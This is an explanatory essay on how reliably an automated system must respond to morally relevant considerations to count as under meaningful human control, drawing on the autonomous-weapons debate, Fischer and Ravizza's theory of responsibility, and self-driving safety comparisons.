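# How reliably an automated system must respond to relevant considerations to count as under human control

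## The question and where it comes from

Meaningful human control is control over an automated system that leaves people responsible for what the system does. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, but researchers now also apply it to self-driving cars, surgical robots, medical diagnosis and hiring software. On one influential philosophical account, a system is under such control only if its behaviour responds to the moral and legal considerations, which philosophers call reasons, that matter to the people behind it. No real system responds correctly every time, so anyone who applies the account has to decide how often a system must do so.

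The account comes from *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018). One of the paper's examples is a program that sorts photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. In the example, the program sorts every new picture correctly, but its answer depends on the snow alone, because most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow and the huskies did not. It would label a husky in the snow a wolf, so its good score is no evidence that it responds to the animal.

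The real classifier did worse than that, by design. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained it on twenty hand-picked photographs, with snow behind every wolf but none of the huskies, to find out whether people would notice the flaw. They showed ten of its answers to 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course. Eight answers were right, and the two errors were a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. Ten of the 27 students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world. That number fell to three after the students saw which parts of the pictures its answers were based on.

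An accuracy score means little unless we know which pictures it covers. The score of eight out of ten depends as much on those ten photographs as on the classifier. A program that answers "wolf" whenever there is snow, and "husky" otherwise, is right only when the background matches the animal. It will score 100 per cent on pictures like the training set, 80 per cent on the students' ten, and zero on a collection of wolves in meadows and huskies on glaciers.

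### Why a person in the loop was not enough

In 2011 the British Ministry of Defence wrote, in a note on military doctrine, that it would be "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without recourse to a human. The ministry thought this would be entirely legal if the controlling system assessed the rules of war properly. Yet in March 2013 the government told Parliament that the operation of weapons would always be under human control. *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper from Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons, pointed out that the two statements were hard to reconcile. Somebody always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, but Article 36 thought that this alone was clearly not enough. It called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks", which meant that an operator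 should know enough about the target, the surroundings and the weapon's effects, start the attack by a positive action, and be accountable for the outcome. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), and *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) both credit Article 36 with the phrase.

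The word "meaningful" in "meaningful human control" signals that having a human somewhere "in the loop" is not enough to make a system acceptable. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memorandum for diplomats, describes a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and has no other information. That person is in the loop but controls nothing that matters. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes (2016) base the idea of meaningful human control on two premises: that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that pressing a button in this way does not count as control.

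The same memorandum gives a military example parallel to the snow. A commander who fires a sensor-fused munition chooses the area it will search. The weapon then strikes the first object that matches a stored profile, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine. A tractor, a lorry or a school bus may also match. The matching heat comes from valid targets in some places and from other vehicles elsewhere, and the commander cannot intervene once the weapon is in the air. Article 36 therefore asked governments whether they could accept a weapon knowing that it would wrongly identify a certain percentage of objects or people as valid targets. A year later, UNIDIR asked whether anyone would agree to a machine that complied with the law of war less than 100 per cent of the time, given that armies expect soldiers to comply in every instance.

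Besides these questions about rates, there was a separate question about the human's part. Article 36 (2014) wanted states to find the threshold below which people can no longer exercise meaningful control, mainly in terms of the information they have and the limits they place on where and for how long a weapon operates. A very reliable machine could still fall below that threshold. Roff and Moyes say that reliability, predictability and transparency strengthen human control but cannot secure it by themselves. How the two questions relate stayed unclear for years, partly because "meaningful human control" had no agreed definition. Horowitz and Scharre worried that the phrase would become a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase". Diplomats at the United Nations took it up, but Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, still found no universally accepted definition.

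### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out to supply the missing theory of human control in a form that engineers could design for. They start from the work of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who tie a person's responsibility for an action to the capacity of the mechanism that produced it to respond to reasons. On this view, a weapon or a car is part of the mechanism through which people act, so the same test can apply to it. They arrive at two conditions, both necessary for human control.

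Tracking is the condition that the system's behaviour would change if the relevant considerations changed. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a thermometer, whose mercury moves when the temperature changes but not when only the humidity changes.

The exact wording comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, published in 1981. Nozick held that a true belief counts as knowledge only if it would have followed the facts had they been different. Take a viewer who watches Roger Federer win match point on television and switches off, sure that Federer has won this year's final. In fact rain had stopped play, the broadcaster was showing last year's match, and Federer went on to win after the rain. The belief is true and the viewer had good grounds for it, but the viewer would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost. Santoni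 de Sio and van den Hoven carry the test over to a military agent who uses some method, M, to find out whether children are present at the target. M tracks the presence of children if two conditionals hold:

1. If children were not present at the target, and the agent used M to find out, M would not indicate that they were present.
2. If children were present at the target, and the agent used M to find out, M would indicate that they were present.

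The conditionals use "would" because they also cover situations that did not occur. A record of past answers covers only those that did, and a snow detector that had so far met wolves only in winter could have a perfect one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* gives the usual reading of the first conditional: of the possible situations in which the proposition is false, we take those most like the actual one and ask what the person would believe there. It also reports that most epistemologists have since rejected this conditional as a requirement on knowledge. Their main complaint is that it would allow a person to know that he has hands but not that he isn't the handless victim of a deceiving demon. This complaint matters little here, because a targeting sensor isn't expected to rule out a deceiving demon.

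Tracking requires the system to get the facts right and to respond to what they mean to the people behind it. Suppose the figures at the target turned out to be young men carrying explosives rather than children. The commander's reasons might then change, and the system's behaviour would have to change with them.

Tracing is the condition that at least one person in the chain of design and use understands what the system can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for its effects. It fails, for instance, when a weapon's programmers know its limits but regard its use as the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what it can do. No individual then meets both parts of the condition. If the weapon kills the wrong people, the result is a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which somebody should answer although nobody meets the conditions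 for being held responsible.

Researchers now apply both conditions to more than weapons. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) adapts them to scientists who rely on machine learning, and *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) adapts them to drivers of partially automated cars. *CARE-Drive* (2026) turns tracking into a test for vision-language models, which process both images and text, because it is still unclear whether these models' driving decisions follow human reasons.

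### "How much" reliability

Read strictly, Nozick's conditionals allow no failures, however rare, in situations close to the actual one. If children are present in even one such situation and M fails to indicate them, the second conditional is false. A system that learns from data and works with probabilities will nearly always fail in some close situation, so on the strict reading hardly any modern system could track anything.

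Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not accept that result. They write that probabilistic systems can satisfy the condition, provided they respond to the world in a satisfactory way. The difficulty follows from their remark that anyone who applies the condition may have to choose "a reasonable threshold", a level of reliability that counts as tracking for the purpose at hand. They give no number and no method for choosing one. In discussing design, they ask for tracking "in a sufficient number of occasions". They suggest that a robot in health care should respond more to signs of a user's distress than a robot in a commercial setting, but they do not set a level for either.

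Tracking the relevant considerations is a necessary condition of human control. The reliability threshold is the minimum rate of correct responses at which people accept a system as tracking. Until somebody sets this threshold, there is no settled answer to whether a given imperfect system is under human control, and whoever sets it largely decides the answer.

As the ten photographs showed, a percentage alone is not enough. Suppose an army requires a sensor to report children within fifty metres of a target, in daylight and open country, on at least 999 occasions in 1,000, and requires tests to establish this with 95 per cent confidence. This invented requirement is more complete than anything in the 2018 paper, but it still has gaps.

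It names one consideration, the presence of children, but omits others that might matter as much, such as whether an adult at the target is surrendering. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that the relevant considerations depend on the task. An automated car should comply with all the traffic rules and some unwritten conventions of the road, but it need not take account of the laws of war. What kind of consideration should count is also disputed. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), which applies the account to AI agents, discusses the argument that a system should track what people ought to care about, and that responding to whatever happens to motivate them is not enough for control.

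The army's requirement does not specify whose considerations the system must respond to. Under the 2018 account, they need only belong to some human along the chain, who may be an operator, a designer or a legislator. Its authors accept the uncomfortable consequence that an indiscriminate weapon tracks even when a commander knowingly uses it for an unlawful attack, because it responds to the commander's own (bad) reasons. Such a weapon might score close to 100 per cent when measured against the commander's wishes but very badly against the law of war.

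Part of the threshold specifies the situations in which the system must respond to relevant considerations, such as daylight and open country. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose defining these situations with a "moral operational design domain". Car engineers use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions under which an automated driving system can function. The moral version also includes the limits within which a system ought to operate. Narrowing the domain can be an easier way to achieve control than improving the machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still be under control on roads that keep cyclists away from it.

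A full threshold limits false alarms as well as misses. A sensor that reported children at every target would meet the 999-in-1,000 requirement perfectly, but it would be useless because it would also report children whenever the area was empty. Those false alarms violate the first of Nozick's two conditionals, and misses violate the second.

People most easily forget the need for confidence. The 2018 definition requires a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive, so a high true rate is not enough if nobody has established it. For example, to be 95 per cent confident that a sensor misses children on no more than one occasion in a thousand, testers need about 3,000 independent trials with children (or convincing dummies) present, without a single miss.

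The reliability required of a system differs from its decision cut-off, the setting that fixes how strong a sign must be before the system reacts. Suppose the army's sensor scores each scene from 0 to 1 and reports children above 0.5. If an engineer lowers the cut-off to 0.2, the sensor will generally miss fewer children and raise more false alarms. This changes neither the sensor's ability to tell children from other things nor the army's requirement, though the sensor may now meet that requirement when it didn't before.

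A decision cut-off and a required level of reliability are easy to confuse because people call both of them thresholds. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe an employer whose software scores job candidates from video interviews, using their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice. The employer sets a pass mark, and the software lists the candidates who reach it. This pass mark is a decision cut-off, which determines who gets to the next round but does not show how often the scores reflect a candidate's suitability for the job. The employer could raise it without learning whether the software responds to the candidates or to the lighting in their rooms.

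There are three main views on where the reliability threshold lies. The first is that a moderate degree of responsiveness is enough, an idea taken from Fischer and Ravizza, with the required level varying by context. The second is that the system must perform as well as a competent human doing the same task. The third is that there is no threshold, because no rate of correct responses, however high, amounts to control.

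## The view that a middle level is enough, adjusted to the context

The middle-level view began as Fischer and Ravizza's theory of the control a person must have over an action to be morally responsible for it. They called this guidance control. A person has it when the action comes from the person's own "moderately reasons-responsive" mechanism, where a mechanism is the process that leads to the action, such as careful deliberation or a drug craving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned the requirement that the mechanism be the person's own into tracing, and the requirement that it be moderately responsive into tracking.

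A person can have guidance control even if they could not have done anything else. Fischer and Ravizza consider what would have happened in other situations only to learn about the mechanism that operates in the actual one. Similarly, a glass is fragile because it would break if dropped, even if nobody ever drops it. Machines have dispositions like this whether or not they have free will, so this theory is easier to extend to them than one that requires a special human power of choice.

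### Strong, weak and moderate responsiveness

In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of *Responsibility and Control*, Fischer and Ravizza (1998) reject one standard as too strong and another as too weak, and settle on one in between.

A mechanism is strongly responsive if, whenever it operates and there is sufficient reason to act differently, the person recognises that reason and acts on it. Hardly anyone meets this standard. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility*, a paper that tests the theory against research on autism, describes a weak-willed shoplifter who knows that stealing is wrong and could resist the desire, but steals anyway. He fails to act on a sufficient reason, so his mechanism isn't strongly responsive. If responsibility required strong responsiveness, he would not be responsible for the theft, and neither would anyone else who knowingly did wrong.

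Weak responsiveness requires only one possible situation in which the same mechanism operates and the person recognises, and acts on, a sufficient reason to act differently. The same paper describes another shoplifter, who would refrain only if an angsty teenager were reading the novel *Ham on Rye* at the café next door. He is weakly responsive, but it would be strange to hold him responsible for that reason. Adding more situations of the same sort does not make responsibility more plausible. McKenna (2005), in *Reasons Reactivity and Incompatibilist Intuitions*, discusses a woman whose willingness to help a man depends on whether he is wearing a Yankees cap. If it also depended on whether he had been singing a Beatles song or smelled of garlic, her pattern of reasons would be just as perverse.

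Fischer and Ravizza set a standard between these by separating receptivity, the capacity to recognise considerations, from reactivity, the capacity to act on those one has recognised. A moderately responsive mechanism must be regularly receptive, which means that the situations in which the person would recognise a sufficient reason form an understandable pattern, and some of the reasons must be moral ones. It need only be weakly reactive, which means that the person would act on such a reason in at least one possible situation.

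Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, explain the pattern with the example of someone who buys a $50 ticket to the Los Angeles Philharmonic. If the price had been $5 million, the buyer would have recognised a sufficient reason not to buy, which shows some receptivity. But suppose the same buyer would have seen nothing wrong with a price of $6 million. Unless something makes sense of this difference, the buyer has not understood why $5 million was too much. To detect such oddities, Fischer and Ravizza propose an imaginary interview in which an outsider who knows the person's values and beliefs asks about real and hypothetical cases, and judges whether the answers are coherent and at least minimally grounded in reality.

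The weak-willed shoplifter is moderately responsive, and so responsible for the theft. He understands that stealing is wrong and that stealing more would be worse, and we can suppose that he would have stopped if a guard had been watching. The shoplifter with the strange interest in other people's reading is not receptive enough to count as moderately responsive.

To compare the definitions, let W be the set of possible situations in which the same mechanism operates and there is sufficient reason to act differently. Let R be the situations in W in which the person recognises that reason, and let A be the situations in R in which the person acts on it.

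- Strong responsiveness: A = W.
- Weak responsiveness: A contains at least one situation.
- Moderate responsiveness: R forms an understandable pattern that takes in some moral reasons, and A contains at least one situation.

A reliability threshold instead sets a minimum for the share of W that lies in A, say 99.9 per cent. Strong responsiveness amounts to a share of 100 per cent, but moderate responsiveness does not specify a share. A person could recognise every reason, act on almost none of them, and still count as moderately responsive. The theory contains no scale of reliability, although the word "moderate" suggests one. When Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote that users of their account may have to choose a reasonable threshold, they were adding to the theory, which does not supply one.

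The theory is more demanding about receptivity, but even there it leaves the required degree open. In a passage that Todd and Tognazzini quote, Fischer and Ravizza write that everyone makes some mistakes and that how much regularity to require is "a matter of judgment".

### Mele's objection

Fischer and Ravizza require a pattern of recognition but only a single instance of action because they hold that reactivity is "all of a piece," meaning that a mechanism that can react to one sufficient reason to act differently can react to any of them. If the weak-willed shoplifter would have stopped for a guard, then he had the power to stop even when his only reason was that stealing is wrong. They don't claim that recognition works this way, since a person who sees one reason may be unable to see another.

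The philosopher Alfred Mele objected that reacting to a sufficient reason in one imagined situation proves too little. His example is Fred, whose agoraphobia is so severe that he has not left his house in ten years, although his family has tried to persuade him and offered many incentives. Fred misses his daughter's wedding. But he is even more afraid of raging fires than of going outside, and if his house had caught fire that day, he would have left it and gone to the wedding. Because he would have reacted to a sufficient reason in that situation, Fred seems to meet the conditions for moderate responsiveness, yet Mele doubts that he is responsible for staying at home.

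In *Replies*, Fischer and Ravizza (2000) accept that Fred is responsible on their theory, but they would not blame him. In their sense, a responsible person is an apt target for attitudes such as resentment and respect, and whether anyone ought to adopt such an attitude is a separate question. They think Fred differs from someone with an irresistible urge, and from someone whose brain another person is manipulating, because his fear is strong but not irresistible. They also suggest that the drastic incentive he needs could help a theory of blame explain why he deserves none.

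Six years later, in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, Fischer (2006) made a further concession: he was willing to strengthen the reactivity condition so that people like Fred no longer meet it. The stronger condition might use "spheres of responsiveness", in which a reaction that occurs only in the outer spheres would not be enough for responsibility. He kept the premise that reactivity is all of a piece, but admitted that it is contentious because someone who can react to any reason may still find it very hard to do so in a particular case. He also acknowledged that the borders of the spheres might be hard to specify, and he did not try to specify them.

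Others have proposed two repairs to the condition, though neither specifies how often the person must react. McKenna would require the person to react in more than one situation, though in fewer than receptivity requires, and he credits Mele with the remark that specifying how many fewer is "a tall order". *Revising Reasons Reactivity* (2014) keeps the theory's basic structure and answers the case of Fred by distinguishing weakly sufficient reasons from strongly sufficient ones.

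The reply from 2000 doesn't help with machines, whoever is right about Fred, because it depends on the difference between being responsible and being blameworthy, and a machine is neither. Consider a care robot that never calls a nurse for a patient in distress, but would call one if the ward were on fire. It has the power to call, but no one would say that it tracks distress. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven seem to agree, though they don't discuss Mele. In their summary of the theory, a person must be able to act on strong reasons "in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances". They count phobias among the excusing conditions, such as that of an agoraphobic who recognises good reasons to go into the street and rescue someone but finds it extremely hard to do so. Their account is therefore stricter about acting on reasons than the theory they took it from.

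### Blind spots in people and machines

The premise that reactivity is all of a piece seems even less plausible when the mechanism is a machine. The snow classifier's success with wolves in winter did not show that it would recognise wolves in a meadow. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also retell a story from the Falklands war, in which a British naval defence system classed an incoming Exocet missile as friendly. Exocets were French, and France was an ally, but Argentinian forces had fired this one. Even if the system had a perfect record against hostile missiles of other types, the crew could not have inferred from that record how it would classify a hostile Exocet.

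A defender of the premise could fairly answer that these are failures to recognise something, and that Fischer and Ravizza claimed unity only for the power to act. In a machine with separate parts, the premise may even be roughly true of the part that acts. Brakes that can stop a car for a lorry can also stop it for a child, once the software has identified the child, though they may not stop it in time at a higher speed or on ice. But some machines have no separate parts for recognising and acting, such as a neural network that converts camera images directly into steering commands. For such a system, one good reaction supports a conclusion only about inputs that resemble the original one in whatever respects the network depends on.

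The theory therefore depends mostly on receptivity, which can also have blind spots. Todd and Tognazzini imagine Tony, who slaps someone to amuse a friend. Tony can recognise everyone's pain as a reason not to slap them, except, inexplicably, this victim's. His receptivity is otherwise regular, and he can act on the reasons he sees, so he is responsible for the slap under the theory. Yet it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not see. Fischer and Ravizza could reply that this pattern is not understandable, so Tony's mechanism fails the test. But then he would not be responsible for slapping anyone else either, even when he knew it would hurt them.

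Todd and Tognazzini consider three repairs:

- They could extend the "all of a piece" premise to recognition, but it is hard to believe that nobody ever has a local blind spot.
- They could restrict the premise to reasons of one type, so that anyone who can recognise one person's pain as a reason can recognise another's. This has some appeal. If a friend admits that it was wrong to break a promise to Jim, but claims to see nothing wrong with breaking one to Jill, we suspect obstinacy. The trouble is that Tony might be blind to pain of every kind and still have a regular pattern across all other reasons.
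- They could require receptivity to the actual reason, meaning that there is at least one possible situation in which the same mechanism operates, the same reason is present, and the person recognises it. This is the repair they prefer.

The restriction to one type is weaker for machines than for people. A zoologist would group a wolf in a meadow with a wolf in the snow, but a classifier that has learned to rely on backgrounds would not. Testers who think the classifier shares their categories will test one member of a type and assume the others would give the same result.

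Receptivity to the actual reason applies better to machines. In testing, it means that each relevant consideration needs its own evidence, because good scores on the others cannot make up for complete failure on one. The army's sensor has to report children on 999 occasions in 1,000. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the children it meets uses a wheelchair, and that the sensor misses all of these and no others. It succeeds on 9,999 occasions in 10,000 and easily meets the requirement, although it does not respond at all to the presence of a child in a wheelchair. But requiring only one recognised case for each consideration would set as low a bar for machines as the fire did for Fred. The example shows the need for a minimum success rate for each consideration, and for each kind of situation in which testers have grounds to expect a different rate.

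### Imagined situations or a record over time

Fischer and Ravizza's interview examines a mechanism by asking about situations. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* gives reasons to doubt that the answers reveal what a person will do. The paper reviews experiments on counterfactual thinking, the ability to reason about how things might have been. In one, autistic participants did as well as the comparison groups when asked what would have followed if a stated event had not happened. Of the participants who got that question right, 44 per cent of the autistic group and 76 per cent of the comparison group also passed a task in which they had to work out for themselves that a character held a false belief. The autistic participants did better in a later experiment that stated the character's belief outright. The paper interprets this to mean that they could draw conclusions from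 an imagined situation described to them, but had trouble producing one unprompted. It argues that a person might therefore meet Fischer and Ravizza's conditions and still not be responsible for some actions.

Testing a machine by interviewing it has the same weakness. A vision-language model might name the right consideration when a tester describes a street scene in words, but overlook it when the only sign of it is a few dark pixels at the edge of a camera image.

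A rival test considers how the mechanism behaves in the actual world over a span of time, rather than in imagined situations. The mechanism passes if it responds to reasons sufficiently often. The length of the span is open and could be a whole lifetime. Fred would fail because he did not leave the house once in ten years, whatever he would have done in a fire. The phrase "sufficiently often" also introduces a rate, which moderate responsiveness lacked. Of the philosophical tests of responsiveness, this one comes closest to what engineers measure.

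Machines are in some ways well suited to a test over time. They can keep complete logs, and identical copies can collect experience in parallel. In a month, 1,000 cars running the same software gather as much experience as one car would in 83 years. However, each significant software update arguably creates a new mechanism, and the old record may not apply to it.

Rare situations are a bigger problem. Suppose the army tests its sensor in 3,000 encounters with children, drawn at random from real life, about the number needed for the 95 per cent confidence it demands. If one child in 10,000 uses a wheelchair, there is about a 74 per cent chance (0.9999 to the power of 3,000) that the test includes no child in a wheelchair. A sensor whose only fault is failing to recognise these children would then finish the test without a miss.

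With software, testers can load the same version again, change one feature of the scene, such as by adding a child-sized dummy in a wheelchair, and compare the results. This comes close to testing Nozick's conditionals by experiment. With a shoplifter, philosophers have to imagine the result, because nobody can return the same man to the same shop in the same state of mind and add a guard. The test across situations therefore suits machines better than it suits people, and it suits machines better than a record over time does. The record is still useful for showing which situations the testers failed to think of and how often each kind comes up.

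A mechanism that passes either test will sometimes fail. *The fallibility paradox* describes a person who performs a fairly demanding task over a long series of trials and is deeply committed to doing her best. She is outstandingly reliable, so she counts as responsive to reasons on every trial, but she will still make a few errors. The theory implies that she is morally responsible for them, which the paper describes as highly counterintuitive. Similarly, a system that meets its reliability threshold counts as tracking even when it gets things wrong. This is easier to accept because nobody blames the system, and the people who approved a rate of one miss in 1,000 could have known that there would be misses.

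### How the required level varies with the setting

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that how responsive a system must be depends on the context, as do which considerations and which people matter. A designer has to settle all three before asking whether the system is under control. The same machine, with the same rate of correct responses, could be under human control in one context but not in another.

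They expect a care robot to be more responsive to signs of distress than a shop robot. A shop robot that fails to notice an upset customer usually just gives poor service, and the customer can walk away. A patient who depends on a care robot may have nobody else in the room to notice their distress.

"More" could mean several things. The care robot might have to catch the same signs more often, missing only one cry for help in 1,000 where the shop robot is allowed to miss one in 20. It might have to respond to more kinds of sign, including silence from a patient who usually talks. Or it might have to give distress more weight against its other tasks, and abandon the medicine round when a patient starts to weep. Only the first of these concerns the reliability threshold in the narrow sense. A buyer who asks only for "a more responsive robot" could get one that detects every shout but doesn't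 respond when a patient goes silent.

Their example of an automated car shows that the required level can also vary within one machine. The car must always obey the traffic rules, but it must follow unwritten conventions only sometimes, such as waving another driver through at a narrow bridge (an example added here). It may ignore individual drivers' private interpretations of the rules.

Taken literally, "always" would bring back strong responsiveness, at least for traffic rules. A car can obey a stop sign only if it detects the sign, and detection is probabilistic. The paper's remarks about probabilistic systems suggest a milder reading, in which the considerations that the car must respond to include every traffic rule, and the response rate for each should be very high. The paper does not specify how high.

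Context thus allows us to rank the required levels more easily than to put numbers on them. It supports the judgement that a care robot needs a higher level than a shop robot, and that a car needs a higher level for red lights than for courtesies. To set a figure, someone also has to weigh how bad the different errors would be. Still, the ranking means that a manufacturer who has tested a robot in shops cannot rely on the same threshold when selling it to hospitals, even if the machine and the signs of distress are exactly the same. But a manufacturer could also get a lower threshold by describing a setting as less sensitive than it is, for instance by selling a companion robot for lonely old people as a consumer gadget. The middle-level view has no rule for classifying such cases.

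### Degrees of control and the need for a line

Coates and Swenson start from the everyday thought that some people are more responsible than others for doing the same thing (*Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, 2012). In their example, Marcia and Thomas each promise to collect a friend from the airport and fail to turn up. Marcia has been suffering from depression and has trouble getting off the couch. Thomas is watching a favourite film on television and does not feel like going. Both are moderately responsive, since either would leave home to escape a fire or to collect a million dollars. Yet Thomas seems more responsible and more blameworthy.

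Coates and Swenson explain the difference between Thomas and Marcia by how much the world would have had to change before each acted on a sufficient reason. A slightly less lazy mood or a different television programme would have been enough for Thomas, but only a drastic change would have got Marcia off the couch. The smaller the change needed for a person to react, the more responsible the person is for not reacting. This makes Mele's worry about Fred a matter of degree. Fred's reaction to a fire counts for something, but not much, because a fire would be a large change from his actual situation.

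Receptivity also comes in degrees. Their example compares two robbers, Alexandra, who is 14, and Davis, who is 37. Neither would have robbed the shop if they had noticed a security camera, so they are about equally reactive to that reason. But a typical 14-year-old is sensitive to fewer moral considerations than an adult and fits them together less well, which makes Alexandra less responsible.

The distance measure can also be applied to machines. Suppose two sensors both miss a child behind a fence. One would have reported the child if the child had stood ten centimetres further left, the other only if the child had stood in the open at noon. Both missed, but the first was much closer to getting it right, and engineers would want to know that. Distance may also be a better measure of the degree of responsiveness than a success rate. The philosopher Storrs-Fox argues that it is a mistake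 to equate the fallibility of an ability with the proportion of scenarios in which a person tries and fails. If that is correct, a success rate is at best a stand-in for the responsiveness that matters, though testers can at least count it.

If control comes in degrees, any single threshold looks arbitrary. If the threshold were 99.9 per cent, a sensor that detects 99.91 per cent of children would be under human control and one that detects 99.89 per cent would not, although they are almost equally reliable. This objection goes further than Coates and Swenson do. They keep a minimum level below which people are not responsible at all, and assign degrees of responsibility only to those who reach it. Fischer and Ravizza treat responsibility itself as a matter of passing a threshold and allow degrees only in blame.

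The objection is weaker than it seems, because an exact figure can be arbitrary even when the range it falls in is not. Nobody can explain why the voting age should be exactly 18 and not a week less, but there are good reasons not to set it at five or forty. For the army's sensor, the choice between 99.89 and 99.91 per cent may be a matter of convenience, but 60 per cent would still be harder to justify than either.

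There could also be several thresholds instead of the single one the objection assumes. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, reject a single standard for all weapons and tie permitted uses to graded levels of human control. For control to be meaningful, people must act as a fail-safe that prevents a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians, remain accountable for what the weapon does, and exercise moral agency in decisions about the use of force. Because it is so uncertain how autonomous weapons will behave, a higher level of control is the default, and lower levels suffice only for exceptions that states have listed in an international agreement. Under one of their rules, an exclusively defensive weapon that targets objects, not people, may select its own targets in a sufficiently structured setting if human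 operators supervise the selection and can override it.

*Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) similarly sorts weapons by the human's role. It would prohibit weapons with a human "out of the loop", who has no part in the attack once the weapon is active. It would accept some weapons with a human "on the loop", who watches and can intervene, and some with a human "in the loop", whose decision the weapon needs before it attacks, but only under restrictive conditions.

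Both schemes grade what the operator does, not how often the weapon responds correctly, so they do not settle how reliable it must be, but they do offer a model for answering that question. A hospital could let a robot with a modest rate of response to distress carry linen, let a better one sit with patients while a nurse watches on a screen, and leave only the best alone with them at night. Each permission would have its own threshold. The thresholds would still be somewhat arbitrary, and phrases like "sufficiently structured" are no more precise than "reasonable threshold". But each threshold would matter less, because a robot that just missed one would move to an easier job instead of being removed from the hospital.

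Adding more thresholds does not remove the need to set them, because the decision to use a system is yes or no, even though its responsiveness varies by degree. A commander either launches the weapon or does not, and on a particular night the ward sister either leaves the robot alone with a patient or stays in the room.

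## The view that the level is that of a competent human

On the competent-human view, a system is responsive enough if it performs as well as a competent human would at the same task in the same conditions. A hospital could then set a figure for its care robot based on how well people already do the job. Under the middle-level view, it would know only that the robot needs a higher threshold than a shop robot. The competent-human standard is most developed for driving, where Parliament has written a version of it into British law.

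### Why people make a natural yardstick

Societies let people drive, nurse and fight, knowing that they will make mistakes. Human error contributed to 88 per cent of the collisions recorded on British roads in 2020, according to the government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026). People still consider drivers in general to be in control of their cars. A supporter of the human benchmark can ask why an error rate that is compatible with control when a person drives should rule out control when a machine does. Nozick's conditionals, read strictly, would disqualify every human driver as well as every learning system.

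Requiring more of a machine than of a competent human can also lead to more crashes. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, published a comparison between human drivers and Waymo's driverless taxis. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety study* (2026) reports that the taxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. At those rates, the taxis had about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 203. A regulator who had kept the taxis off the road until they were flawless would therefore have allowed about 139 more crashes, assuming that people would have driven the same miles instead.

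The comparison also uses events that people can count, such as crashes and insurance claims. Police forces and insurers recorded human crashes long before there were driverless cars. One insurance study cited in *Automated vehicles* covered 25.3 million Waymo miles and found 92 per cent fewer claims for bodily injury than among the general driving population. Such a figure may be wrong, but other researchers can check it, which they cannot do with a standard like "a sufficiently broad range of circumstances".

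### Soldiers as the benchmark

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made a similar case for weapons. He argues that an autonomous weapon need not follow the laws of war perfectly, only better than soldiers do, and that machines might one day manage this. A machine doesn't fear for its life or take revenge for a dead friend, so it can hold its fire when a frightened or vengeful soldier would shoot. It could also combine information from many sensors faster than a person can, and a robot that served alongside soldiers could report their crimes.

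When UNIDIR asked about machines that sometimes break the law, it compared them with what armies expect of soldiers. Arkin argues that the relevant comparison is with what soldiers actually do under stress, which falls short of what armies expect.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report the opposite view, that robots in the near future will be unable to make the legally required distinctions. The law requires an attacker to tell combatants from other people, judge whether the force is proportionate, and decide whether the attack is militarily necessary. This view may be compatible with Arkin's claim, which is about what machines might become able to do. But it does make his argument conditional. If a weapon followed the law better than soldiers do, insisting on soldiers would lead to more civilian deaths.

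This benchmark would be much harder to test for weapons than for cars. For cars, researchers divide crashes by miles driven. For unlawful killings, they would need to know how often soldiers could have killed unlawfully, including the times they held back, and then test the weapon in comparable situations. The human benchmark is much less appealing in practice when nobody has a good estimate of the human error rate.

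### Which human?

"As safe as a human driver" can mean as safe as the average driver or as safe as a careful and competent one. The average includes people who drive drunk, exhausted or while looking at a phone, which a careful and competent driver does not do. A regulator can instead set a fixed limit on harm, such as a maximum number of deaths per million hours of driving.

The gap between average and careful drivers could be large. Suppose that drivers in some region cause 100 crashes a year, and that impaired, distracted or reckless drivers cause 40 of them while covering a tenth of the miles. The other, careful drivers cause 60 crashes over nine tenths of the miles, so their crash rate is two thirds of the average. An automated car that crashed 20 per cent less often than average would still crash 20 per cent more often than the careful drivers.

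As adopted in 2022, the European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 on the approval of fully automated vehicles gives a fixed rate of one death per ten million hours of operation as an indicative criterion for bringing a system to market. Its drafters derived the figure from accident data on buses, coaches, lorries and cars, so it still reflects human driving indirectly. Manufacturers may use other measures if they can show that the risk is not unreasonable. At this rate, only one or two deaths would be expected in 270 million miles driven at an average of 20 miles an hour, too few to establish whether a fleet had met the criterion.

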